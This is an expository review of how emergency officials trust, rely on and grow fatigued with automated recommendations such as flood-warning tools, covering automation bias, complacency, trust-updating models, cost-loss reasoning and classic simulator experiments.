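# Trust, reliance and fatigue when officials use automated recommendations over repeated emergencies

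## What officials do with automated advice, and the terms for it

Emergency officials decide which ambulance to send, which road to close, whom to warn and whom to evacuate. Increasingly, they make these decisions with an automated recommendation, which is an alert, a ranking or a proposed action that a computer system produces and a person may accept or reject. Researchers have studied how people use such advice since personal computers spread in the 1980s. Early work focused on industrial controls and aircraft, while recent work has used online volunteers. Researchers want to know when people follow the advice too readily, when they ignore it, and how experience changes both. Few have tracked emergency officials, who receive the advice repeatedly, but often months apart.

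A hypothetical duty officer in a river county gets a recommendation from a flood-forecasting tool about four times a year, usually at night and in heavy rain, to evacuate a mobile-home park on the low bank. She has perhaps forty minutes to decide. She can read the river gauges herself, call the weather service, send a deputy to look at the bridge, or simply follow the recommendation. If she orders an evacuation and the river doesn't flood, a few hundred residents lose a night's sleep, and some of them will be slower to leave next time. If she doesn't order one and the river floods, some residents may drown.

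### What officials receive in 2026

Tools similar to the duty officer's already exist. *Upstate Researchers Help Develop New Flood Evacuation* (2023), a local news report, describes a free tool from Clemson University and its partners that forecasts floods, identifies roads at risk and generates rerouting plans for evacuations in South Carolina. In Galveston County, Texas, a flood-warning system has sent alerts to responders and residents since April 2026, according to Axonis (2026), one of the two companies behind it. The system's owners can also set it to switch on sirens and barriers automatically. Honolulu plans a more cautious system. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *Honolulu emergency managers want AI to help spot floods earlier* (2026), the city has set aside $300,000 for a system that will use machine learning to flag floods from cameras and gauges. The head of emergency management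 told the council that an official would verify every conclusion, which would put that official in the same position as the duty officer.

Officials also receive automated advice at other points in an emergency. Some dispatch centres use software that analyses a call in progress and alerts the call-taker to a probable cardiac arrest, and some ambulance services use programs that propose which vehicle to send. The US Department of Energy has used Dataminr software since January 2025 to detect incidents around its nuclear-security sites. The department wrote that the software replaces a large team, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department offloads some emergency operations to AI*. Officials have adopted chatbots largely without permission. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* describes a county emergency manager who published an inaccurate chatbot-made graphic of the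 winds expected from Hurricane Isaias in 2026. Most agencies forbid their staff to use chatbots, but the experts Grist interviewed are sure that many use them anyway.

The number of products on sale is a poor guide to how much officials use them. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the US market for the research organisation RAND, counted 1,179 products, of which 53% were for disaster response and more than 40% were general-purpose software not designed for emergencies. It did not examine which products offices use or how well these perform, but its evidence suggests that most state and local offices are at the earliest stage of adoption. Emergency managers in workshops could nevertheless name 40 possible uses, according to StateScoop. Few emergency officials therefore have long experience with automated advice, and much of the evidence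 below on experience comes from other occupations.

### Trust, reliance and compliance

Trust is an attitude. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) adopts John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 definition, which in essence says that a person trusts a system when she expects it to help her reach her goals. The term applies only when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire, and the questionnaires vary widely. Participants in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* answered a single question on a five-point scale, while those in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* answered twelve on a seven-point scale.

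Reliance is the behaviour of letting advice settle a decision, whether or not the person says she trusts it. A duty officer who saw the tool go wrong twice last winter may think poorly of it and still follow it at three in the morning because she has no time to check anything else. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, also notes that a person may distrust a system and have to rely on it. This happens outside emergencies too. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it.

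People may rely on automation more or less than their reported trust suggests. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed decades of research on operators and found that some who reported high trust chose to work by hand, while others who reported low trust over-used a poor system, particularly under a heavy workload. A survey in which officials say they distrust a tool is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it in an emergency.

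When the advice takes the form of alerts, Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two behaviours. A person complies when she acts because the system has issued an alert. When the system issues none, she may assume that all is well and neither check nor act. The alarm literature calls this second behaviour "reliance", but that word also covers following advice in general, so "reliance on silence" is a safer name. The X-ray screening study measured compliance as the share of alerts that participants confirmed, and reliance on silence as the share of bags that participants passed when the aid reported no threat. If the duty officer acts on 30 of 40 alerts, her compliance is 75%. If she reads the gauges herself on 50 of 1,000 wet nights without an alert, her reliance on silence is 95%.

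According to Drnec and colleagues, operators who see the system miss real events begin to monitor more closely and rely less on its silence, while frequent false alarms lower their compliance with its alerts.

Suppose that over ten years the river flooded after 30 of the tool's 40 alerts. The tool's positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 75%, and its false alarm ratio, the share that are wrong, is 25%. The false alarm *rate* divides the same ten false alarms by all the days without a flood, about 3,600, and comes to about 0.3%. A vendor may quote the false alarm rate, but the false alarm ratio measures how often the alerts an official receives are wrong.

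Calibration is the match between a person's trust and how dependable the system is in the case at hand. Kohn and colleagues connect poor calibration with misuse of a system or with disuse, which means leaving a useful system aside. The duty officer's tool might do very well in slow winter floods and badly in a summer cloudburst. An officer who believes it is right three times in four would then be correct on average, but would trust it too little in the winter floods and too much in the cloudburst.

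### Agreement and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. It is tempting to read it off the record as the share of recommendations that officials accept. That does not work. Here are three invented careers with the same tool, 40 recommendations each, of which 30 were right (the flood came) and 10 were wrong:

| The officer | Agrees with the tool | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Decides correctly |
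|---|---|---|---|---|
| follows everything | 40 of 40 | 30 of 30 | 10 of 10 | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| tells good advice from bad fairly well | 30 of 40 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 10 | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| hardly tells them apart | 30 of 40 | 23 of 30 | 7 of 10 | 26 of 40 (65%) |

An official who always agrees with the tool catches none of its errors, and one who agrees 75% of the time may be showing good judgement or almost none. Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that a person who accepts every suggestion from an accurate system may perform well but is merely complying.

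*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two other common measures of reliance, which share this weakness. The switch fraction is how often people drop their first answer for the system's. The weight of advice is how far they move towards the system's answer. It is calculated as the final estimate minus the first, divided by the advice minus the first. If a duty officer expected the river to crest at 4 metres, the tool predicted 5 and she settled on 4.8, the weight is 0.8. Whether she was right to change her estimate depends on where the river crested, which neither measure takes into account.

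In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people online to judge used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and specifications. The added detail made people follow the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not help them tell good advice from bad. The increase came on cars for which the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged the material so that agreement did not make the verdict more likely to be right. Judging car prices is very different from responding to floods, but a duty officer who sees the gauge model and the radar model agree could easily make the same mistake.

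A proper test needs to know what the person thought before the advice arrived. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which in the duty officer's terms has four outcomes:

- She meant to wait, the tool rightly urged evacuation, and she changed her mind (correct AI reliance).
- She meant to wait, the tool rightly urged evacuation, and she waited (incorrect self-reliance).
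- She rightly meant to wait, the tool wrongly urged evacuation, and she waited (correct self-reliance).
- She rightly meant to wait, the tool wrongly urged evacuation, and she gave way (over-reliance).

In a laboratory, the experimenter asks for a participant's first judgement before showing the advice. During a flood, the recommendation may well arrive first, and nobody records what the officer would have done without it. Operational logs can then provide an agreement rate and sometimes a record of what the river did, but not these four counts. Laboratory studies have a different limitation, which is their reliance on novices, who were participants in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance in the review by Raees and Papangelis.

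### Automation bias, complacency and the two kinds of fatigue

Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of searching for information oneself, and taking wrong actions or missing necessary ones as a result. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its chance of failure warrants. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by the kind of failure that reveals them, which is wrong advice for automation bias and missing advice for complacency. A duty officer shows automation bias if a gauge has stuck, the tool advises that the park need not be evacuated, and she accepts this without ringing the deputy at the bridge. She shows complacency if the data feed has died, so that no alert can appear, and she spends six hours on road closures without looking at the river, provided the feed fails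 often enough to warrant a check.

The definition of complacency is disputed. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) summarise the usual definition in three parts: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less than some norm requires, and performance fails as a result. They note that the last part is somewhat circular, because a lapse then counts only if something went wrong. The alternative is to compare how often people look with how often they ought to look. This is fairer to the operator, since it may be rational to look rarely at a system that rarely fails, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to work out the right rate.

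Complacency is also different from trusting too much. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Merritt and colleagues add that other work can pull attention away even when trust is low, so a sceptical official can also become complacent on a busy night.

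Fatigue also has two meanings. Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after many of them, especially false or unhelpful ones. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of drivers, gives the usual explanation that a false alert damages the warning system's credibility, so people comply less with the next one. Operator fatigue is reduced alertness from lost sleep, long hours or long unbroken work. Rest would help an officer who is exhausted sixteen hours into a shift, but not one who is just back from two weeks' holiday and responds less to alerts because the last five were false. Residents tire of warnings as well, and Grist describes such "warning fatigue" in Montecito, California, where a mudslide killed 23 people weeks after a wildfire evacuation, but that concerns how the public responds to officials, not how officials respond to their tools.

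### How emergencies differ from other repeated decisions

The duty officer gets four cases a year, while someone who prices cars with an AI system gets dozens of similar ones in an hour. The officer's cases also vary, since one flood follows a week of rain, another a burst levee, and a third a storm over ground bared by fire. Many officials see far fewer cases. Rob Dale, who runs emergency management in a quiet Michigan county, told Grist that he had drafted practice alerts with AI but had never had to send one. With so few cases, an official's estimate of a tool's reliability stays uncertain for years, and a software update during that time can make the old cases a poor guide to the new version.

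Feedback on a recommendation comes late or not at all. If the officer evacuates the park and the water stops at the doorsteps, it is unclear whether the recommendation was right. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that calibrated trust presupposes a knowable right answer, a stable standard to measure the system against, and a fixed set of goals and options. They think these conditions hold for well-defined problems but not for ill-defined ones. A flood decision involves both kinds of problem. Anyone can check the forecast against the height of the crest the next morning, but that doesn't establish whether it was right to move three hundred people in the dark because of the forecast, and the officer never sees what would have happened had she chosen otherwise.

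The two kinds of error also differ greatly in the harm they do. Suppose, for illustration, that failing to evacuate before a flood is twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation. Then the officer should order people out whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 5%. A tool built on that threshold can give sound advice even though no flood follows most of its alerts, so a high false alarm ratio may reflect caution rather than a defect. The same weights change the ranking in the table of the three careers. If each needless evacuation counts as 1 and each failure to evacuate before a flood as 20, the officer who follows everything has errors worth 10 points, the one with good judgement has 63, and the one who hardly tells good advice from bad has 147. Following every alert comes out best, but it would look best only until residents who had left home ten times for nothing began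 to stay put, an effect that the totals leave out.

Finally, the official answers for the result. WTOP News' *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions* (2026) notes that evacuation orders in the United States often depend on people making hard decisions under pressure. It makes this point in its account of the Texas floods of July 2025, which killed more than 130 people and led to an outcry over the warnings. Accountability could lead a duty officer to follow a recommendation she doubts, because an override would be hard to defend at an inquiry, or to not act on one she believes, because she would be held responsible for the order.

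## Models of how trust changes from one emergency to the next

In her first winter, the duty officer has no track record by which to judge the flood tool, only the vendor's description, half a day's training and the opinion of a colleague in the next county. Each alert adds a little evidence. Researchers have built formal models of how people adjust their trust in response to such evidence, and how they should. They tested most of these models on volunteers who made dozens of decisions within hours or days, so applying them to an official who gets four alerts a year is an extrapolation.

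### Trust in place of full understanding

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely and no written procedure fits the situation. An officer who could follow every step of a tool's hydrology would hardly need to trust it, because she could check its forecasts herself. In Lee and See's model, trust combines with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of using the system to form an intention to rely on it, but a shortage of time can still keep a person from acting on that intention.

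People base their trust on what a system has done so far (its performance), how it works (its process) and what its designers built it for (its purpose). A new user has seen little of its performance, so early trust can rest largely on purpose, and also on hearsay. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted the delay. If a duty officer gets only four alerts a year, what a colleague in the next county says about the system may influence the officer's trust for a long time.

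Trust and use also reinforce each other. A person who distrusts a system doesn't use it, so she sees little of what it can do and has no reason to change her mind. According to Lee and See, a small difference in initial trust can therefore lead one person to hand over control and another to work entirely by hand, which widens the difference in their trust. The strength of this loop depends on the type of system. An operator can see how well an automatic pump controller works only by letting it run the pump, whereas an officer who ignored a forecast can still compare it with the river. A flood system that raises barriers by itself would be more like the pump controller.

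### Trust against self-confidence

In the early 1990s John Lee and Neville Moray studied people running a simulated pasteurisation plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. Trust alone did not explain their choices. According to Lee and See, operators tended to choose manual control when they had high self-confidence and little trust in the system, and automatic control when they had low self-confidence. Lee developed the idea in his doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992).

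The comparison is sensible if the official judges both herself and the tool accurately. Suppose she reads a slow winter flood correctly 85% of the time and a summer cloudburst 50% of the time, and the tool is right 75% of the time in both. She should prefer her own reading in winter and the tool's in summer. But people can misjudge themselves as easily as they misjudge the machine. Lee and See describe a study in which participants had more confidence in their own ability than in an automated aid, although the aid was built from their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. In another study, errors by a car navigation system reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. An official who has worked one river for twenty years may likewise drop a tool after an error that would not stop a newcomer from using it. She may be right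 to, if those years taught her to read the river, but familiarity does not guarantee skill.

### Learning a tool's reliability from a few events

A standard way to model how much an official should learn from ten alerts is to use the Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, here the share of the tool's alerts that are correct. Its two parameters work like counts and both start at 1, which treats every reliability between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Each correct alert adds 1 to the first parameter, and each wrong alert adds 1 to the second. The best single estimate of the tool's reliability is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

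After ten alerts, nine of them correct, the officer's distribution for the tool's accuracy is Beta(10, 2). Her estimate is 10/12, or 0.83, with a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.98. At four alerts a year, this has taken two and a half years, and she still can't rule out an error rate as high as two in five or as low as one in fifty. After ten years and 40 alerts, 30 of them correct, her distribution is Beta(31, 11), with an estimate of 0.74 and an interval from about 0.60 to 0.86.

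These intervals hold only if the alerts are equally reliable in every kind of flood. If seven of the first ten alerts came in winter and were all correct, and two of the other three, which came in cloudbursts, were correct, her estimate for cloudbursts is Beta(3, 2). That has a mean of 0.60 and an interval from 0.19 to 0.93, so she still knows almost nothing about how reliable the alerts are in cloudbursts.

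With so few cases, the starting point matters a great deal. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use a version of the rule that makes the starting point explicit:

estimate = (S × p₀ + c) / (S + c + f)

Here p₀ is the reliability a person expects beforehand, S is the number of observations she counts that expectation as, and c and f are the numbers of correct and wrong outcomes she has seen. Two officers who each see two errors in their first four alerts can both update correctly and still reach different estimates. One began with no opinion (p₀ = 0.5, S = 2) and now estimates the reliability at 0.50. The other believed a vendor's figure of 95% and gave it the weight of twenty observations (p₀ = 0.95, S = 20), so she now estimates it at 0.88.

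The model also has an awkward consequence for good tools. If a tool is wrong one time in ten, the chance that ten alerts contain no error is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.35. For more reliable tools the chance is higher still:

| How often alerts are wrong | Chance of seeing no error in 10 alerts | Chance of seeing no error in 40 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 6% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10 | 35% | 1.5% |
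| 1 in 100 | 90% | 67% |

Two out of three officers who used the best of these tools for ten years would never see a false alarm. The third would probably see one, from which she would learn that the tool can fail but little about the conditions in which it does. Users of better tools therefore have less chance to learn where the tools fail. Their own experience won't be enough, but they could also study errors from other counties or from simulations.

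After a software update, an officer can shrink both counts, which widens the interval again. If she instead multiplies the old counts by 0.9 at every new alert, she bases her estimate on roughly the last ten alerts, so she notices changes sooner but never becomes very sure of her estimate.

### How people's trust departs from the model

Biswas and colleagues compared people's reported beliefs with this kind of updating. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 trials, a participant saw the system's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct and reported how likely the system was to be correct in future. Two thirds of the reports (67.3%) did not change after the feedback. On average, beliefs moved about half as far as the model required, but when only the reports that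 changed are counted, they moved about 95% as far as required.

The data do not establish that people learn in rare, well-judged jumps. Analysing only the reports that changed favours large changes, and participants who changed their minds slightly may not have bothered to enter a new answer. For an emergency office, this matters mostly for measuring trust, because an official who gives the same trust rating before and after a false alarm may have changed her mind slightly or not at all.

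People also give failures more weight than successes. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2021) keep the Beta distribution but give successes and failures different weights, which they estimate for each person. If, for illustration, a failure counts three times as much as a success, nine correct alerts and one wrong one give Beta(10, 4) and an estimate of 0.71, compared with 0.83 under equal weights. Lee and See reach a similar conclusion from older work, in which trust tended to depend on a system's worst behaviour.

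Yang, Guo and their colleagues also found that trust settles with experience, as the Beta model predicts. In the model, one more false alarm would lower the trust estimate from 0.83 to 0.77 after ten alerts, but only from 0.74 to 0.72 after forty. Some people's trust does not settle, however. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (Dekarske, Kong and Joshi, 2024) describes how researchers in this area sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", "oscillators" and "disbelievers". The participants worked with simulated robots that advised them on dangers inside buildings, a task somewhat similar to emergency work. A county's duty officers could include all three types, in which case their average trust might not describe any one officer.

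In the Beta model, the order of events makes no difference, so nine correct alerts and one wrong one give Beta(10, 2) whether the error came first or last. But Lee and See report that people trust and rely on a system less if it starts out unreliable, even after it improves. Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, found the same pattern in a simulation of people supervising autonomous ships, where early faults damaged trust more than later faults of equal size. They tested only part of the simulation model on people, with 30 participants.

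The type of error also affects trust. In studies that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. This is reasonable, since a duty officer can learn to subtract half a metre from the forecasts of a tool that always puts the flood crest half a metre too high. Counting alerts only as right or wrong does not show whether the errors are consistent.

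### Models with memory

Lee and Moray described the persistence of trust with an equation that Dekarske and colleagues write out as follows:

Trust(t) = φ₁ Trust(t−1) + A₁ Performance(t) + A₁φ₂ Performance(t−1) + A₂ Fault(t) + A₂φ₃ Fault(t−1) + a(t)

The model calculates current trust as a fraction φ₁ of trust at the previous trial, plus the effects of current and previous performance and faults, plus random variation a(t). The data came from the pasteurisation plant, where a pump failed for one trial on one day and for every trial on another. Participants rated their trust on a ten-point scale. According to Lee and See, a time-series analysis of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in operators' reliance.

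The equation implies that the loss of trust is greatest immediately after a fault and then shrinks by a constant fraction with each event. Suppose a false alarm lowers trust by three points and 70% of the loss carries over from each event to the next. After four trouble-free events, about 0.7 points of the loss remain. A laboratory participant would go through those events in an afternoon, but the duty officer would take a year. Because the equation counts trials rather than months, it does not predict whether a quiet summer restores her trust, leaves her annoyed or lets her forget how the tool behaves.

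Dekarske and colleagues used an online search game to test whether trust depends on earlier rounds. Eighty people rated their trust in a series of automated partners over 63 rounds. Models that included earlier rounds predicted the next rating moderately better than models that did not. The improvement was clearest in the group whose partners' ability changed often, and the researchers suspect that recent rounds affected trust more than older ones.

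Other models treat trust as a hidden state and infer it from what people do, without using ratings. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) cites a hidden Markov model by Li, Lu and Yin, which estimates a person's trust and uses it to predict whether she will follow the next recommendation. In a simple version, the officer is either in a high-trust state, where she follows 95% of recommendations, or in a low-trust state, where she follows 50%. Each outcome changes the chance that she switches state.

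Suppose an official has a 70% chance of being in the high-trust state, where she rejects 5% of recommendations, and a 30% chance of being in the low-trust state, where she rejects 50%. If she rejects a recommendation, the chance that she is in the high-trust state falls to 0.70 × 0.05 / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50), or 19%. If she accepts it, the chance rises only to 82%. A single rejection is far more informative than an acceptance because people in both states accept often. Unlike an agreement rate, the model can also represent an official who is drifting towards abandoning the tool while her logged decisions show no change.

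The model attributes every rejection to low trust or chance, but the officer may trust the tool and reject its recommendation because she has seen that the bridge is dry. The model also needs many decisions to estimate the chances of switching. Forty decisions in ten years would be too few for a reliable estimate unless the modeller pooled data from several officials, who may not resemble one another.

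### Feedback that depends on the decision

All these models assume that the person finds out whether the system was right. Biswas and colleagues told participants after every trial whether the system was right, even if they had not used its advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment on choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions. But emergency officials often get feedback on only one of their options, and their own action can change what they see.

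A hypothetical tool warns of floods so that engineers can lower a reservoir upstream. Of its 40 alerts, 30 are correct, meaning the river would have flooded if nobody had acted. The engineers act every time and prevent 20 of the 30 floods, so the officer sees only ten. If she counts the other 30 alerts as false, she estimates the tool's positive predictive value as 0.26, the mean of Beta(11, 31), when it is actually 0.75. Her estimate would be even lower if the engineers prevented more of the floods.

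Comparing the forecast with the river would not show whether the forecast was right, because the engineers changed the river when they responded to the alert. The officer would have to use another model's estimate of the flood that would have occurred without their response, or leave some alerts unanswered at random, which no county would permit. Forecasts are easier to check when the response is evacuation, because emptying a mobile-home park doesn't change the height of the crest.

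Selective feedback can also make a tool seem more accurate than it is. When the tool gives no warning and a minor flood covers an empty field at night, perhaps nobody reports it. If half of the missed floods go unreported, the officer will believe that the tool misses half as many as it does, and she will rely on the absence of a warning more than she should.

### When a likely false alarm is worth acting on

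Whether an official should follow a tool depends on the stakes as well as the tool's reliability. The cost-loss rule, which is standard in the economics of forecasting, takes the stakes into account. Suppose acting costs C whether or not a flood comes, and an unprepared community loses L if it does. If acting prevents the whole loss, the official should act when the probability of a flood exceeds C/L. The earlier threshold of about 5% follows the same logic, but it was based on comparing the harm of a needless evacuation with the *extra* harm of missing a necessary one.

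With a cost of 1 and a loss of 10, the threshold for acting is a 10% chance of a flood. If 100 alerts each carry a 20% chance, acting on all of them costs 100, while ignoring them all costs 200, because 20 floods are expected, each causing a loss of 10. A rational official therefore acts every time and accepts about 80 false alarms. If evacuation prevented only half of the loss, the threshold would double to 20% and she would be indifferent between acting and not acting.

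The rule changes what the officer should learn from her record. Suppose she starts with no opinion of the tool and sees only false alarms. After n of them, she estimates the chance that the next alarm is real at 1/(2 + n). This is 10% after eight false alarms, so she has reason to stop complying only after the ninth, when it falls below 10%. If she weights failures three times as heavily as successes, she reaches that point after three. This asymmetry can therefore lead an official to abandon a useful warning system years too early.

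It also shows how strong her own evidence must be before she overrides a good tool. An alert that is right 75% of the time gives odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a flood, and the 10% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. To justify staying put, her evidence must be at least 27 times as likely on a night without a flood as on a night with one. A deputy's report from the bridge that the river has been falling for two hours might be strong enough, but a vague feeling that the rain is easing is not.

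Some measures of calibration don't distinguish bad decisions from unlucky ones. Henrique and Santos define miscalibration as the reward lost compared with the choices that would have been best in hindsight. By that measure, all 80 needless evacuations above count as miscalibrated trust, although ordering them was the right policy.

The rule's weakness is that it treats each alert separately, leaving out residents' memory of earlier false alarms. *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness and the efficiency of flood early warning systems* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) describes a simulation that includes this memory. In the simulation, correct warnings raise the community's trust in the warning system and false alarms lower it. Floods also leave a collective memory that fades. Trust and the memory of past floods together determine how many people prepare when the next warning comes,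 and preparation determines how much damage a flood does.

In the model, collective trust mattered more in a society protected by levees, where floods are rare, than in one that lives with frequent floods. It also mattered more as forecasts became more skilful, so a forecaster with accurate forecasts still has to consider the public's response when she chooses a warning threshold. The model is deliberately simple, and it concerns residents rather than the officials who warn them.

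A hypothetical example shows how the best warning threshold can shift. Two counties each have 30 floods. The cautious county warns before all 30 but also issues 120 false alarms, after which only half of its residents leave when told to. This protects as many households as a full evacuation in 15 floods. The stricter county misses six floods but issues only 24 false alarms, and 80% of its residents leave when told to, which is equivalent to a full evacuation in about 19 floods. The stricter county does better here, but the result depends on how steeply compliance falls as false alarms increase, which has to be measured.

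### Whether rare checking can be rational

The cost-loss rule also applies to checking. Looking at the gauges takes time from road closures and phone calls, and that time is mostly wasted when the tool's data feed rarely fails. Gegoff and colleagues summarise a related argument from engineering models of monitoring, which are based on the assumption that people look at a source according to the value of what they may find and the time and effort of looking. It is therefore adaptive to verify a system less when it has a long record of reliability, but people then accept its rare wrong advice uncritically.

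Moray and his colleague Toshiyuki Inagaki used this reasoning to argue against the idea of complacency. Even an operator who checks at the ideal rate will miss some failures, so a missed failure does not prove that she checked too seldom. In a passage from 2000, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that people use the label "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when poor system design may be at fault. Lee and See note that Moray later called the ideal pattern "eutactic" monitoring, which balances the burden of checking against the probability of failure.

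A small model makes the balance concrete. Let each check cost k, let the feed fail at a rate of λ per hour, and let every hour with an undetected failure cost d. If the officer checks every T hours, a failure lasts T/2 hours on average before she finds it. Her total cost per hour is k/T + λdT/2, which is lowest when

T = √(2k / λd)

Suppose the feed fails once in 1,000 hours and an hour of unnoticed failure is as bad as five checks. The best interval between checks is then 20 hours. If engineers make the feed four times as reliable, the interval rises to 40 hours. It would also double if checking became four times as burdensome because the officer was very busy. Checking only once in a 20-hour stretch is therefore not a fault on her part.

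The argument depends on two conditions that tend not to hold in emergencies. The first is that all the harm is counted, including harm to people other than the officer. In a storm, an unnoticed failure might be a hundred times as harmful, since residents could drown, and the best interval between checks falls from 20 hours to two. The second is that the feed is no more likely to fail when a failure would do more harm. Storms cut power lines and wash away gauges. If the feed is also ten times as likely to fail in a storm, the best interval is 38 minutes. An officer who kept to her quiet-day habits during the storm would check about a thirtieth as often as she should.

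Dependence between systems causes a similar problem. If two tools each fail one time in a hundred and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in 10,000 cases. If the failures come from a gauge that both tools read, they fail together about once in a hundred cases, and comparing the tools will not reveal the error.

People probably don't work out anything like the ideal interval. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) instead explains complacency with a computer simulation built on networks of simple units. The simulation accounts for the basic complacency effect and for the effects of varying reliability and occasionally returning control to the operator. If complacency arises through this general type of learning, how often an official checks will reflect her most common experience, which is long runs of quiet days with a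 working feed.

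## Single-session experiments on over-reliance and distrust

Long runs of trouble-free operation may teach people to stop checking automation. In the early 1990s, psychologists working with the US space agency NASA produced this habit on purpose by controlling how often the automation failed. Later experimenters used the same approach to study people who follow wrong advice and people who reject good advice.

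### Complacency in a flight simulation

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed high or low throughout for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

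After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. The constant-reliability group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so constancy seems to matter as well as high reliability. Merritt and colleagues, summarising the same experiment, describe complacency as greatest when reliability was both high and constant.

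*Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) adds that the participants were not pilots, and that they detected more than 70% of malfunctions when they monitored the systems entirely by hand. People with the same skills therefore did much worse when part of the job was automated. In another experiment that Merritt and colleagues describe, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task manually.

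The complacency disappeared when Parasuraman and his colleagues removed the two manual tasks. Participants who had only the automated system to watch caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Those who had all three tasks probably gave more attention to the manual ones because neglecting them had immediate effects. A person who stops tracking sees the target drift within seconds, whereas a person who stops looking at the gauges sees no consequence until the automated routine misses something.

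Researchers moved the automated display to the centre of the screen to test whether participants seemed complacent simply because they were looking at another part of it. According to Merritt and colleagues, people still became complacent. In eye-tracking studies, operators who missed failures looked at the automated part of the display less often than operators who caught them. Together these results suggest that people choose, perhaps without noticing, to direct their attention elsewhere, even when the automated display is better positioned.

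Gouraud and colleagues propose that people don't use some of the freed attention for anything useful. They cite a simulator study in which pilots flew a landing approach and periodically reported their thoughts. When automation increased and the pilots didn't have to act on the system, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning the flight ahead. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether complacency causes the wandering thoughts or the reverse. The single-task result of 1993 doesn't fit their proposal well, since people monitoring a screen with nothing else to do should be prone to daydreaming, but half an hour may be too short for boredom to build up.

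The 1993 experiment suggests that a duty officer is more likely to miss a failed data feed during a busy flood than on a quiet night.

### Following wrong advice

In the 1993 experiment, the automation failed by missing something. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) also had their automation give wrong instructions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half with a computer aid and half with instruments alone. The researchers told both groups that the instruments were 100% reliable, so students with the aid could check it against the instruments at any time.

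Participants using the aid made errors of omission when they failed to respond to an event because the aid had not pointed it out. They made errors of commission when they followed its recommendation although their training and the instruments contradicted it. People also overlook things without a computer, but students without the aid were better at catching the events that it missed. Skitka's *Automation*, her final report to NASA, concludes that at least the errors of omission would not have occurred without the aid.

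The aid nevertheless improved average accuracy. Skitka reports that students with the aid responded correctly 88.67% of the time and students without it 83.68%. The aid itself was right on 88% of events. The report is inconsistent about whether these averages include the events on which the aid failed. If they do, the aided students did almost exactly as well as they would have by obeying the aid every time.

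The aid was right on 88 out of 100 events. Someone who followed it on all of those, and did as well as the unaided students on the other 12, would have responded correctly to about 98. The aided students scored about nine fewer. An agency that compared only the averages would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would not discover that people had stopped contributing anything of their own.

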